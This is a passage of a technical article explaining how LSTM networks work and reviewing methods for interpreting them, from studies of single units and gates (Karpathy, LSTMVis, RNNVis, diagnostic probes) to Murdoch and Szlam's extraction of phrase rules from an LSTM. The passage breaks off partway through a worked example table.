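# Explaining LSTM Networks by N-gram Rules and by What Single Units and Gates Respond To

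## How an LSTM works and what an n-gram is

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time. It carries a memory, stored as a vector of numbers, from each step to the next. Learned values between 0 and 1, called gates, control how that memory changes. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), and by the mid-2010s it was a standard part of systems for translation, speech recognition and text classification. Transformers, which can process all the words of a training text in parallel, have since replaced it in large language models. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) now covers LSTMs in its second volume, well after transformers. Most attempts to explain what LSTMs learn date from 2015 to 2022 and concern networks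 that are tiny by current standards.

Suppose an LSTM trained on several hundred thousand labelled restaurant reviews correctly classifies a new review as negative. It may have responded to one phrase, such as "cold and overpriced", in effect added up the unpleasant words, or given everything after "but" more weight than everything before it. The correct classification is consistent with all three, and reading the weights directly is hopeless because there are so many. The network trained on such reviews in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) has about 1.7 million weights in its recurrent layer alone.

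### Word vectors and the recurrent state

A network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each word in a table that gives every word in the vocabulary its own vector. Murdoch and Szlam used vectors of 300 numbers. Training can adjust these word vectors (also called embeddings) along with the other weights, and words with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors.

The simplest recurrent network keeps one state vector $h_t$ and updates it at each word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, write the update as $h_t = g(Uh_{t-1} + Wx_t)$, where $x_t$ is the vector of the current word, $U$ and $W$ are learned matrices and $g$ is a squashing function. The network uses the same matrices at every step. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends in the same way on the previous word and $h_{t-2}$, $h_t$ depends on the whole text so far.

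Training passes an error signal backwards from the output through every step, and in a simple recurrent network each step multiplies that signal again. Over many steps the signal tends to shrink towards zero or grow very large, so the network has little chance of learning that a word forty positions back mattered. The LSTM counters the shrinking by adding a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which changes mainly by addition.

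### The equations

With $U$ and $W$ in the same roles as before, the LSTM that Murdoch and Szlam describe computes six things at each step:

$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(U_c h_{t-1} + W_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

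The matrices $U$ and $W$ and the bias vectors $b$ are learned. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Both $c_0$ and $h_0$ are zero. A unit is one coordinate of these vectors together with its gates. Some authors call it a cell or neuron.

Despite its name, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of its old content the unit keeps, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content, which can be positive or negative, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state $h_t$. The output layer and the next step's gates depend on the cell state only through $h_t$, so a unit can hold a value for a long time without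 affecting them while its output gate is near 0.

Every gate in an LSTM depends on the previous hidden state as well as the current word. The same word can therefore strongly affect a unit in one sentence and hardly affect it in another, so an explanation cannot assign each word a fixed effect.

The 1997 design had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) explain in *LSTM* that later researchers added one so that a network could reset itself on long continuous input. They also compared the standard version with eight variants, over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found the forget gate and the final $\tanh$ to be the most critical components. (Their standard version also has "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the cell state; the equations above omit them.) *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) reports that a network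 with only a forget gate did better than the full LSTM on five tasks.

That paper also describes the practical trick of starting training with a positive forget-gate bias, commonly 1, which helps the cell retain its value. With small weights and a bias of 0, a forget gate starts at about 0.5, so only about a thousandth of the original value is left after ten steps. A bias of 1 raises the gate's starting value to about 0.73, which leaves about 4 per cent after ten steps.

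### One unit over three steps

This example uses invented numbers for a single unit. At the first word, its input gate is 0.9 and its candidate is 0.8, so it adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to a cell state that starts at zero. It adds very little at the next two words. The table shows the cell state in two runs that add the same amounts and differ only in the forget gate's values at steps 2 and 3.

| Step | New content (input gate × candidate) | Cell state if the forget gate is 0.95 | Cell state if the forget gate is 0.05 |
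|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.734 | 0.05 × 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03 | 0.95 × 0.734 − 0.03 = 0.667 | 0.05 × 0.086 − 0.03 = −0.026 |

A forget gate of 0.95 keeps most of what the first word added to the cell state, while a gate of 0.05 removes nearly all of it, leaving little except the latest word's contribution. The output gate then determines how much of the cell state the rest of the network receives. If the output gate is 0.9 at step 3, the unit with the 0.95 forget gate outputs 0.9 × tanh(0.667), or about 0.52. If it is 0.1, the unit outputs about 0.06, even though its cell state is still 0.667.

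A forget gate must stay very near 1 to preserve a value through a long text. Over 160 steps, a gate that stayed at 0.95 would leave about 0.03 per cent of the original value; at 0.99 it would leave 20 per cent, and at 0.999 about 85 per cent. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) found units in trained networks whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9. During training, the error signal is multiplied by the same gates, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a forget gate close to 1 also lets this signal travel back through many steps without decaying. Because the cell state changes only by scaling and adding, its final value is a sum with one term per word, each scaled by all the later forget gates. Murdoch and Szlam turned this expansion into phrase scores.

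### From the last state to an answer

After the last word, at step $T$, a classifier has to turn the hidden state $h_T$ into a decision. It computes one score per class, $W_i h_T$, where $W_i$ is a learned row of weights for class $i$, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{W_i h_T}}{\sum_j e^{W_j h_T}}$$

If the score is 1.2 for "positive" and −0.3 for "negative", the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.18. They depend only on the difference between the scores. In this set-up, a word near the start of the review can affect the answer only through $h_T$. Some designs remove this restriction. For example, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, averaged the LSTM's outputs over all positions and classified the average.

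An LSTM can also learn without labels, as a language model that predicts the next word or character. Researchers attach the softmax layer at every step, with one score for each word or character in the vocabulary. The correct answer at each step is the word or character that comes next in the text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer, and training lowers the average loss. Karpathy and colleagues trained such models character by character on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters, 87 distinct symbols) and on the source code of the Linux kernel.

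Whether an LSTM is a classifier or a language model affects what we should expect its units to track. A classifier gets one label for a whole review, so tracking anything unrelated to that label doesn't help it. Because a language model gets a target at every position, it can lower its loss by tracking many things, such as whether a quotation is still open or whether the subject of the sentence was plural. A unit that follows quotation marks is therefore unsurprising in a language model but would be rather odd in a sentiment classifier, so a finding about one type of LSTM does not necessarily apply to the other.

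### N-grams

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or characters. "Not worth it" is a 3-gram, or trigram, and it contains two bigrams, "not worth" and "worth it". An n-gram language model predicts the next word from the previous $n-1$ words alone, and in its plainest form it does so by counting:

$$P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_1 \dots w_n)}{C(w_1 \dots w_{n-1})}$$

Here $C$ is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from a collection of 9,332 sentences, mostly questions about restaurants. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the bigram model gives "want" a probability of 827/2,533, or about 0.33, after "i". Most of the other word pairs in the example's small table never occur in the collection.

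Counting handles word sequences that are missing from the training text badly, because it gives them a probability of zero. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a training text in which people go to a shelter to adopt a dog, a puppy or a kitten, but never a cat. Counting gives "cat" a probability of zero in that context. Smoothing methods replace the zero with a default value, but they can't use the similarity between cats and kittens. Word vectors capture that similarity, and a neural network can take the vectors of the last few words as its input. Cotterell and colleagues stress that such a network is still an n-gram model, because it ignores all earlier words.

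N-grams can also serve for classification. A linear classifier on n-gram counts gives each n-gram $g$ a learned weight $w_g$ and scores a text by

$$s = b + \sum_g w_g \cdot \mathrm{count}(g)$$

with a positive $s$ meaning, for instance, a positive review. Such a model hardly needs explaining. If "good" has a weight of +1 and "not good" a weight of −2.5, then a review containing "not good" gets both, for a net −1.5, and anyone can read off why. It is the natural standard of comparison for attempts to restate an LSTM as a list of phrases.

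### Two collections of reviews

Much of the work on sentiment uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. It contains 11,855 sentences from movie reviews. A parser split the sentences into their grammatical parts, giving 215,154 distinct phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a scale from very negative to very positive. Because the ratings cover parts of sentences as well as whole ones, a network's phrase scores can be compared with human judgement. Socher and colleagues noticed that most short phrases were neutral and that strong sentiment tended to build up in longer ones, which suggests that two or three words may not be enough to explain a network's verdict. The two-class version has 6,920 training, 872 development and 1,821 test sentences.

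The Yelp polarity dataset is much larger, and its texts are much longer, averaging 160.1 words according to Murdoch and Szlam. Zhang and colleagues assembled it from a 2015 release by the review site Yelp. It contains 560,000 training reviews and 38,000 test reviews, half positive and half negative. Both papers count one and two stars as negative, but Zhang and colleagues describe the positive class as three and four stars, while Murdoch and Szlam describe it as four and five.

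In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a linear classifier using the 500,000 most frequent n-grams of up to five words mislabelled 4.36 per cent of the Yelp polarity test reviews, against 5.26 per cent for their LSTM. A classifier using only single-word counts mislabelled 7.76 per cent. On Amazon reviews, with 3.6 million training examples, the LSTM did better than the n-gram classifier, with an error rate of 6.10 per cent against 7.98 per cent. Short phrases therefore carry enough information to label nearly all Yelp reviews correctly, and if a list of phrases can approximate an LSTM on any dataset, it should do so on Yelp. But the LSTM may not use the same phrases, or phrases at all, because two models can agree on most reviews for different reasons.

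### A fixed window against an open-ended state

An LSTM differs from n-gram models in that its recurrent state can in principle carry information across any distance. An n-gram language model cannot use words outside its window, and an n-gram classifier counts distant words separately, without recording how they relate.

Karpathy and colleagues tested this with character-level models. On *War and Peace*, their best LSTM reached a loss of 1.082, against 1.195 for an n-gram model with a window of 20 characters. This means the LSTM gave the right character a geometric average probability of about 0.34, and the n-gram model about 0.30. Widening the window from 7 to 20 characters barely changed the n-gram model's loss. On the Linux code, where longer windows did help, the gap was smaller, with a loss of 0.84 for the LSTM and 0.889 for the n-gram model. They called this weak evidence that the LSTM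 used information from beyond 20 characters, partly because the n-gram model's smoothing method was made for words.

The 1997 paper reported that LSTMs could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, but they seem to use much less context on ordinary text. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018) found that a standard LSTM language model effectively used about 200 tokens (roughly, words) of context, regardless of the model's size. Word order mattered over a shorter stretch, which *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) gives as the last 50 words. Beyond that, the model seems to have retained roughly which words had occurred. An average Yelp review would fit within 200 tokens, although a classifier may not have the same range as a language model.

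To find out what an LSTM has learned, researchers can start from its outputs or from its internal units. If they start from an output, they look for the phrases that drive it, such as three words in a review that pushed the answer towards "negative". The result looks like an n-gram model and, like one, misses whatever depends on distant words or on context outside the phrase. If they start inside the network, they look for a unit whose value follows some recognisable property of the text. Karpathy and colleagues, for example, found one that switches on inside quotation marks. This approach can capture information held over hundreds of characters, but as Murdoch and Szlam objected, most units are hard to interpret, and watching a unit's value change often does not reveal which inputs mattered for a particular output.

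## Looking at single cells and gates, 2015 to 2017

It is easy to set an LSTM's weights by hand so that one unit records whether the text is inside a quotation. The unit stores a large value at the opening mark, holds it with a forget gate near 1 and clears it at the closing mark. Before 2015 it was unclear whether ordinary training would produce such a unit. Training might fail to find the right weights, and in practice it cuts off the error signal after a fixed number of steps. Karpathy and colleagues, who cut it off after 100 characters, looked for such units in their character-level models of *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source. As far as they knew, nobody had demonstrated one in a network trained on real text.

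### Units that follow quotations, lines and brackets

Their networks had one to three layers and between about 50,000 and 1.3 million weights. Each layer after the first took the hidden state of the layer below as input. To inspect a unit, they ran the network on some text and coloured each character by the tanh of the unit's cell state at that point, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

One unit starts each line at a high value that falls slowly with every character until the line break, so it roughly indicates how long the line already is. Other units switch on inside quotation marks, the conditions of "if" statements, or comments and strings in the code. Another unit's value rises as the code becomes more deeply indented.

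In one example, the quotation unit stayed on for about 230 characters, although the error signal travelled back at most 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that such units first develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every position, so a rule such as "keep this value until the closing mark" has no built-in limit on length. One way to test the idea would be to train a network only on short quotations.

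In a blog post from May 2015, Karpathy estimated that about 5 per cent of units had an interesting and interpretable function, which would be about 26 units in a layer of 512. The post also shows four units from a model trained on Wikipedia's source text, which Karpathy picked because they looked interesting. One is active inside web addresses, and another drops sharply after the first "w" of "www". A third is active inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but only from the second bracket onwards, so something else in the network, probably a different unit, must register the first. The fourth changes roughly linearly from the start of a link to its end. Karpathy called these readings "slightly hand-wavy", since the hidden state is large and spreads much of its information over many units.

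The published evidence for each unit is a few coloured passages, with no figures for how often the quotation unit is off inside a quotation or on outside one.

### How often the gates open and close

For every gate, Karpathy and colleagues measured the fraction of time it spent below 0.1 ("left-saturated") and above 0.9 ("right-saturated"). Some units had forget gates that were almost always right-saturated, so they worked as nearly perfect integrators, keeping a running sum of whatever their input gates let in. A unit whose forget gate was consistently left-saturated would be purely feed-forward, responding to the current input and keeping nothing from before, but they found no such units. They also found no output gate that was always open or always shut.

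In the higher layers, many gates were often near 0 or near 1, almost like switches, while first-layer gates spent most of their time in between. Karpathy and colleagues saw this in all their models and could not explain it.

They saw something similar in the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate cell state. A GRU updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

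where the update gate $z_t$ sets how much of the old state the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ replaces. A second gate, the reset gate, sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. In the first layer, update gates were rarely below 0.1 and reset gates almost never above 0.9, which suggested that this layer barely used its previous state. The LSTM's first layer may also have a short memory, because a forget gate near 0.5 loses most of a value within a few steps. That would describe what the layer does without explaining why training produces it.

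A threshold of 0.9 is also too low to identify long memory. To keep half of a value after 230 characters, as the quotation unit might need to, a forget gate would have to stay at about 0.997. The unit could also hold its value by adding back what the forget gate removes. If the cell state is 1 and the forget gate is 0.9, adding 0.1 at every step keeps the state at 1 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1). So forget-gate values alone do not determine how long information lasts.

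Some later work nevertheless treated persistence as a sign of importance. Salton and Kelleher (2018), in *Persistence pays off*, argued that an LSTM favours recent input because its memory fills up and the forget gates then clear older content. They gave a word-level language model the average of all its earlier hidden states, which gives more weight to information the gates kept for many steps. They reported state-of-the-art results for a single model on a standard test text. These results fit their account of the gates, but they based that account on the equations and did not measure gate values.

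### Predictions that depend on distant text

Karpathy and colleagues also tested whether the networks' predictions depended on distant text. Their best LSTMs had a lower test loss than the 20-character n-gram model on both texts, although the n-gram model took up 3 gigabytes and the largest network took up only 11 megabytes.

To find the source of the LSTM's advantage, Karpathy and colleagues compared the average probability each model gave to each correct character. On the Linux code, the LSTM did best relative to the n-gram model on characters that structure a program, such as braces, brackets, semicolons and tabs. The n-gram model did relatively better on various capital letters and digits. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM had a clear advantage on the carriage return, which ends a line about every 70 characters. The line-length unit helps predict it by tracking how long the line is so far,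 which a 20-character window is too short to show.

The closing brace in C code allows a more precise test, because it can come anywhere from a few characters to several hundred after its opening brace. They grouped the closing braces in the test text by this distance. Up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better than the n-gram model. Beyond that, the opening brace is outside the n-gram model's window, and the probability it gave to the closing brace stayed roughly constant, as one would expect of a prediction made without information about the opening brace. The LSTM did much better at distances up to about 60 characters, and its advantage slowly shrank at longer distances.

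I find no fault with this as evidence of long-range memory.

The closing-brace comparison covers every closing brace in the test text and measures predictions, whereas the coloured passages only illustrate a unit's values. But it does not show how the LSTM makes its predictions. An LSTM could predict many closing braces from the indentation, without matching them to their opening braces, and Karpathy and colleagues did not disable any unit to see whether the LSTM's advantage disappeared.

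These networks often made mistakes in longer structures. An LSTM that Karpathy trained on the source files of an algebraic geometry textbook sometimes opened a proof and later closed it as a lemma. Another, trained on Linux code, closed its brackets correctly but often used variables that it had never defined.

### What a larger network gets right

The LSTM learned short patterns first. Karpathy and colleagues compared its predictions during the first three passes through the training text with those of small neural networks given only the last few characters. The LSTM initially behaved most like the one-character network, then like the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn. In the samples in Karpathy's blog post, spaces between words similarly appeared first, followed by short common words by iteration 500 and mostly well-spelled words and names by about iteration 2,000.

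They also sorted the errors that remained after training, counting a prediction as an error if the model gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. On *War and Peace*, the best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 test characters, or 42 per cent. They then removed the errors in stages:

| Errors removed, in this order | Share of the best LSTM's errors |
|---|---|
| At least one n-gram model, with n from 1 to 9, predicted the character correctly | 18% |
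| The word had already appeared in the recent text | 6% |
| The word was rare in the training text | 9% |
| The character followed a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |

The categories are applied in order, so an error that fits two of them counts only in the earlier one. In the repeated-word category, if the LSTM failed to predict the letters of "Mary" once, it almost always failed in nearly the same way when the name came up again, although a name that has just occurred is likely to recur. The network had apparently not learned a general way to reuse a recent word, even though it could keep track of a quotation for 230 characters.

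The best of the smallest LSTMs, which had about 50,000 weights, made about 184,000 errors. The best LSTM overall had 26 times as many weights and made about 44,000 fewer errors. Most of this reduction, about 36,000, was in n-gram errors, which the model could have avoided by using only the last few characters.

This is compatible with the long-range units, because few characters depend on distant text. With a carriage return about every 70 characters, the test text contains fewer than 5,000 of them. Even if the larger network had corrected every one, that would be few compared with 36,000. One unit may also be enough to follow line length or quotations, so the small network may already have had such units, though Karpathy and colleagues did not report checking. By contrast, the spelling of thousands of words gives a larger network much more to learn.

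Karpathy and colleagues took the result as some evidence that progress would need new architectures as well as larger networks. Two networks, the larger with 1.3 million weights, are weak evidence for that conclusion, although a new architecture later replaced the LSTM.

### Ranking the contexts that excite a unit

Colouring text works for a few units, but someone has to notice the pattern. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, proposed a procedure that works the same way for every unit. They ran a network over a collection of sentences and stored each unit's value after each word, which gave a table with one row per unit and one column per word position. They sorted each row and printed the words leading up to the highest values, usually as trigrams or 5-grams. A person then looks for what these contexts have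 in common.

They applied the method to Imaginet, a network that *Learning language through pictures* (2015) had introduced. It reads captions of photographs through two separate GRUs that share their word vectors. The visual pathway predicts a numerical description of the photograph from the whole caption, while the textual pathway is a language model that predicts the next word. These are some of the trigrams that Kádár and colleagues found:

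| Pathway | Some of one unit's top contexts | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | "cables on it", "camera parts and", "cords and cables" | Home electronics |
| Visual | "two teddy bears", "teddy bears posing" | Teddy bears |
| Textual | "other cars driving", "watches cars racing" | A vehicle, then a verb of motion |
| Textual | "food on a", "vegetables on a" | Food, then "on a" |
| Textual | "on the shore", "at the end" | A preposition, "the" and a noun |

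The visual units in the table respond to topics, while the textual units respond to something closer to grammatical templates. One textual unit's top 5-gram contexts included "a dog pokes his head" and "white cat sticking his head". The difference makes sense because a photograph's content depends mostly on the things in it, while the next word depends heavily on grammar.

Kádár and colleagues checked this impression across all units by calculating the mutual information between each unit's value and its context, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They used either the words themselves or their grammatical roles as contexts. The textual units had higher mutual information than the visual units, and the gap was much larger for grammatical roles than for words. This supports the contrast between the two kinds of units without relying on anyone's interpretation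 of a list.

Some units carried information forward. One visual unit had a moderate value after "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". It seems to respond most to a food that accompanies another food, which a list of the words that give it the highest values would not show. But Kádár and colleagues plotted only sentences in which the unit's value was in its top tenth, so the plots do not show how it behaves in ordinary captions.

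Labelling a unit by its top 20 contexts can mislead, because in a collection of 100,000 words they make up only 0.02 per cent of positions. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 4.5 after phrases about food and 4.0 after nearly every preposition. Its top 20 contexts would all be about food, and the label "food unit" would miss most of what it does. To justify the label, one would also need to know how often the activation is high after other phrases and how often it is low after phrases about food.

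Ranking by highest value is also a poor fit for LSTMs. Imaginet's units range from 0 to 5, so a unit at its lowest value is off. An LSTM's hidden state ranges from −1 to 1, and the ranking would miss strongly negative values, which can carry as much information as positive ones.

A unit with a high value may matter little to the output, although Kádár and colleagues explicitly assumed that high values indicate importance. In an output layer, a unit's direct contribution is its value multiplied by a learned weight, so a value of 4.5 with a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.045, while a value of 0.5 with a weight of 2 contributes 1. Imaginet's visual pathway also predicts from the last state alone, so a unit that peaks in mid-caption and then returns to zero can affect the prediction only through its earlier effects on other units.

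*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) addresses a narrower limitation: a search can only find phrases that occur in the collection. It describes a rebuilt Imaginet and compares corpus search with methods that construct an artificial input to activate a unit as strongly as possible. The comparison again measures success by how high the unit's value goes, so it cannot settle whether high values matter.

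### Tools for searching many units at once

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) was one of two interactive tools that moved the focus from single units to groups. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require these units to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase. The tool then searches a large text for other passages where many of the same units are above the threshold, and displays the best 50 matches beside annotations such as parts of speech.

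Strobelt and colleagues first tried their tool on an artificial language of nested brackets up to four levels deep, where several units turned on specifically at the fourth level. In a language model of newspaper text with 650 units per layer, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned other noun phrases, many beginning with different words. Selecting a phrase that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases. They noted that the tool cannot confirm such a pattern, so they separately computed the set of active units for every phrase in an annotated collection. These sets largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases.

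They rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning in text, apart from units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. But in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units turned on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. They attributed this difference to the more regular long-term structure of the music data, which suggests that a unit's readability depends partly on what the network has to predict.

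Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a tool called RNNVis around averages instead of peaks. For an LSTM, the expected response of unit $j$ to a word $w$ is the average change in its cell state when the network reads that word:

$$\hat{s}_j(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t:\, w_t = w} (c_{t,j} - c_{t-1,j})$$

Here $N_w$ is the number of times the word occurs. A unit's explanation is the list of words with the strongest responses, positive or negative. In one language model, two units both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

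Ming and colleagues found that a word generally changed almost every unit and that a unit could respond strongly to many words, so they sorted units and words into matching clusters. In an LSTM language model with 200 units per layer, prepositions fell into one word cluster and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" into another.

An average hides the effect of context, which the gates exist to provide. Ming and colleagues give an example from a 50-unit GRU trained to classify Yelp reviews. The word "though" produced a larger change towards negative sentiment in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than when the two halves were swapped. The averages still helped the team find a fault. Words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the negative cluster, which led the team to discover that positive reviews outnumbered negative ones by about three to one. After they balanced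 the data and retrained, test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 per cent. But if they also rebalanced the test reviews, the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Where the grammatical information is

All these methods start from the cell state or hidden state. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, compared both states with the gates. They trained LSTMs with 64 units on text in 16 languages and correlated every unit and gate with properties of the input. Some cell-state units correlated strongly with the number of words read so far, much like the line-length unit, but no gate or hidden-state unit did.

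One English unit was strongly active at determiners such as "a". It stayed strongly active when the researchers shuffled the words of the sentence, so it was responding to the word and not its position. A list of top contexts lacks this simple control. Another unit depended on context, and was active at a preposition that introduced a noun phrase but not at one that belonged to the verb, as in "spill over".

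Qian and colleagues then took one component at a time and trained a simple classifier on all 64 of its values to predict grammatical properties of the current word, such as its part of speech. The input and forget gates generally gave the best results and the cell state the worst. They concluded that gates encode more linguistic knowledge than memory cells.

The equations suggest that a property of the current word should be easier to recover from the gates than from the cell state, even if the gates do nothing specifically grammatical. The network computes each gate afresh from the current word's vector and the previous hidden state, whereas the cell state mixes the current word with everything kept from earlier words. Qian and colleagues also split the data at random by word occurrence, so the same words appeared in training and test data. The classifier could often succeed by identifying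 the word and assigning its usual part of speech.

Their comparison of tasks is more convincing. They trained a language model and a sentiment classifier on the same sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Both had units that tracked sentence length, but only the language model had units that responded strongly to function words, and part of speech was much harder to recover from the sentiment classifier. The training task therefore strongly affects what a network's units respond to. The division is not absolute, since a language model described in 2017 had a unit that tracked sentiment.

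### Testing a hypothesis with a probe

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks*, applied the visual methods to a GRU with 15 units, small enough to inspect completely. The network read arithmetic expressions such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" one symbol at a time and predicted the result.

Two units changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, and on the plots they looked equally likely to store the current operation. But their output weights differed. One unit contributed negatively to the predicted result, while the other contributed hardly anything. Units that behave similarly on a plot can therefore have quite different direct effects on the output.

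The gate statistics gave only clues and did not explain how the network did arithmetic. Most update gates saturated mainly in one direction. Some units kept their old state much of the time, and a few did so more often in longer expressions. (In this paper's equations, an update gate near 1 keeps the old state, the reverse of the convention above.) Several reset gates were mostly near 0, so their units largely ignored the previous state when computing new content.

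Hupkes and colleagues therefore started from explicit hypotheses. A network could work recursively, calculating each bracket separately and storing the unfinished results, or it could keep a running total and record whether to add or subtract the next number. The two strategies require different intermediate values. After the "three" in 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), a network using the recursive strategy should hold −1, the value of the current bracket, while one keeping a running total should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

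They then trained a linear model to predict these values from the hidden state at every step. They called this model a diagnostic classifier, more commonly known as a probe. Because it uses all 15 units, it can find information that no single unit holds. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the recursive values. A separate probe identified whether the network should be adding or subtracting with 93 per cent accuracy on expressions of that length.

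The running-total account was only approximate. The probe's values changed smoothly at every symbol, whereas the hypothesis predicts jumps, and its accuracy was low for expressions whose brackets nest to the right. Hupkes and colleagues also warned against applying the method uncritically to gates. A gate affects the network only through multiplication and a nonlinear function, so a linear probe may miss relevant information, while a more powerful one may compute information that the network never uses.

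The same concern applies to linear probes on the hidden state. A successful probe shows that a value can be recovered from the units, but the network may not use it. Ablation is a more direct test, in which researchers set a unit to zero and measure which predictions get worse. Researchers later applied it to units that carry grammatical number.

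## Turning an LSTM into a list of phrase rules, 2017

In a paper for the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations, Murdoch and Szlam started from the LSTM's output instead of its units. They split the score for each class into one factor per word, searched for phrases whose factors were consistently large, and ranked those phrases. They then used the ranked list by itself as a classifier, which let them measure how much of the LSTM's performance the phrases could reproduce.

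Attempts to restate neural networks as rules are much older. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces them to the end of the 1980s. In the 1990s, some researchers turned recurrent networks into finite automata. Some methods derive rules from individual units, while others use only the network's inputs and outputs. Murdoch and Szlam combined the two approaches. They used the network's internal values to score words, but their rules map words directly to classes.

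### Dividing the output among the words

The probability of class $i$ depends on $e^{W_i h_T}$, where $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$ is the final hidden state. The first method divides $\tanh(c_T)$ by looking at how much it changed at each word. Since the cell state starts at zero,

$$\tanh(c_T) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \left[\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})\right]$$

This is a telescoping sum: every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last one remains. Multiplying by the output gate and the class weights, and then exponentiating, turns the sum into a product of one factor per word:

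$$e^{W_i h_T} = \prod_{j=1}^{T} \beta_{i,j}, \qquad \beta_{i,j} = \exp\left(W_i\left(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1}))\right)\right)$$

The factor $\beta_{i,j}$ is the cell-difference score of word $j$ for class $i$. A score above 1 favours the class, a score below 1 counts against it, and a score of 1 means the word made no difference.

The score $\beta_{i,j}$ measures the change when the network reads the word, but later forget gates may erase most of that change. Murdoch and Szlam found that this produced many false positives, words with high scores that had little to do with the final answer. Their second method tracks each word's contribution through to the end of the text.

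Write $a_t = i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$ for the new content that enters the cell state at step $t$, which I'll call the word's write. Over three words, the update rule gives

$$c_1 = a_1, \qquad c_2 = f_2 a_1 + a_2, \qquad c_3 = f_3 f_2 a_1 + f_3 a_2 + a_3$$

In general, the final cell state is the sum of every word's write multiplied by all the later forget gates:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\right) \odot a_j$$

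The additive score uses the same telescoping trick on the running total of these surviving writes:

$$\gamma_{i,j} = \exp\left(W_i\left(o_T \odot \left(\tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{j} e_k\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{j-1} e_k\Big)\right)\right)\right)$$

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, describe the same score more simply. At each step, they calculate how much the part of the current cell state that will survive to the end would contribute to the class score, and call this the "net load". The logarithm of a word's additive score is how much the word raises or lowers the net load.

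### "Great but dull"

An invented example with one unit shows how the two scores differ. The unit's writes are 0.8 for "great", 0 for "but" and −0.9 for "dull", in that order. The forget gate is 0.5 at "but" and "dull", and the output gate and the weight for the positive class are both 1.

| Word | Write | Cell state after the word | Cell-difference score | Part of the write that survives | Additive score |
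|---|---|---|---|---|---|
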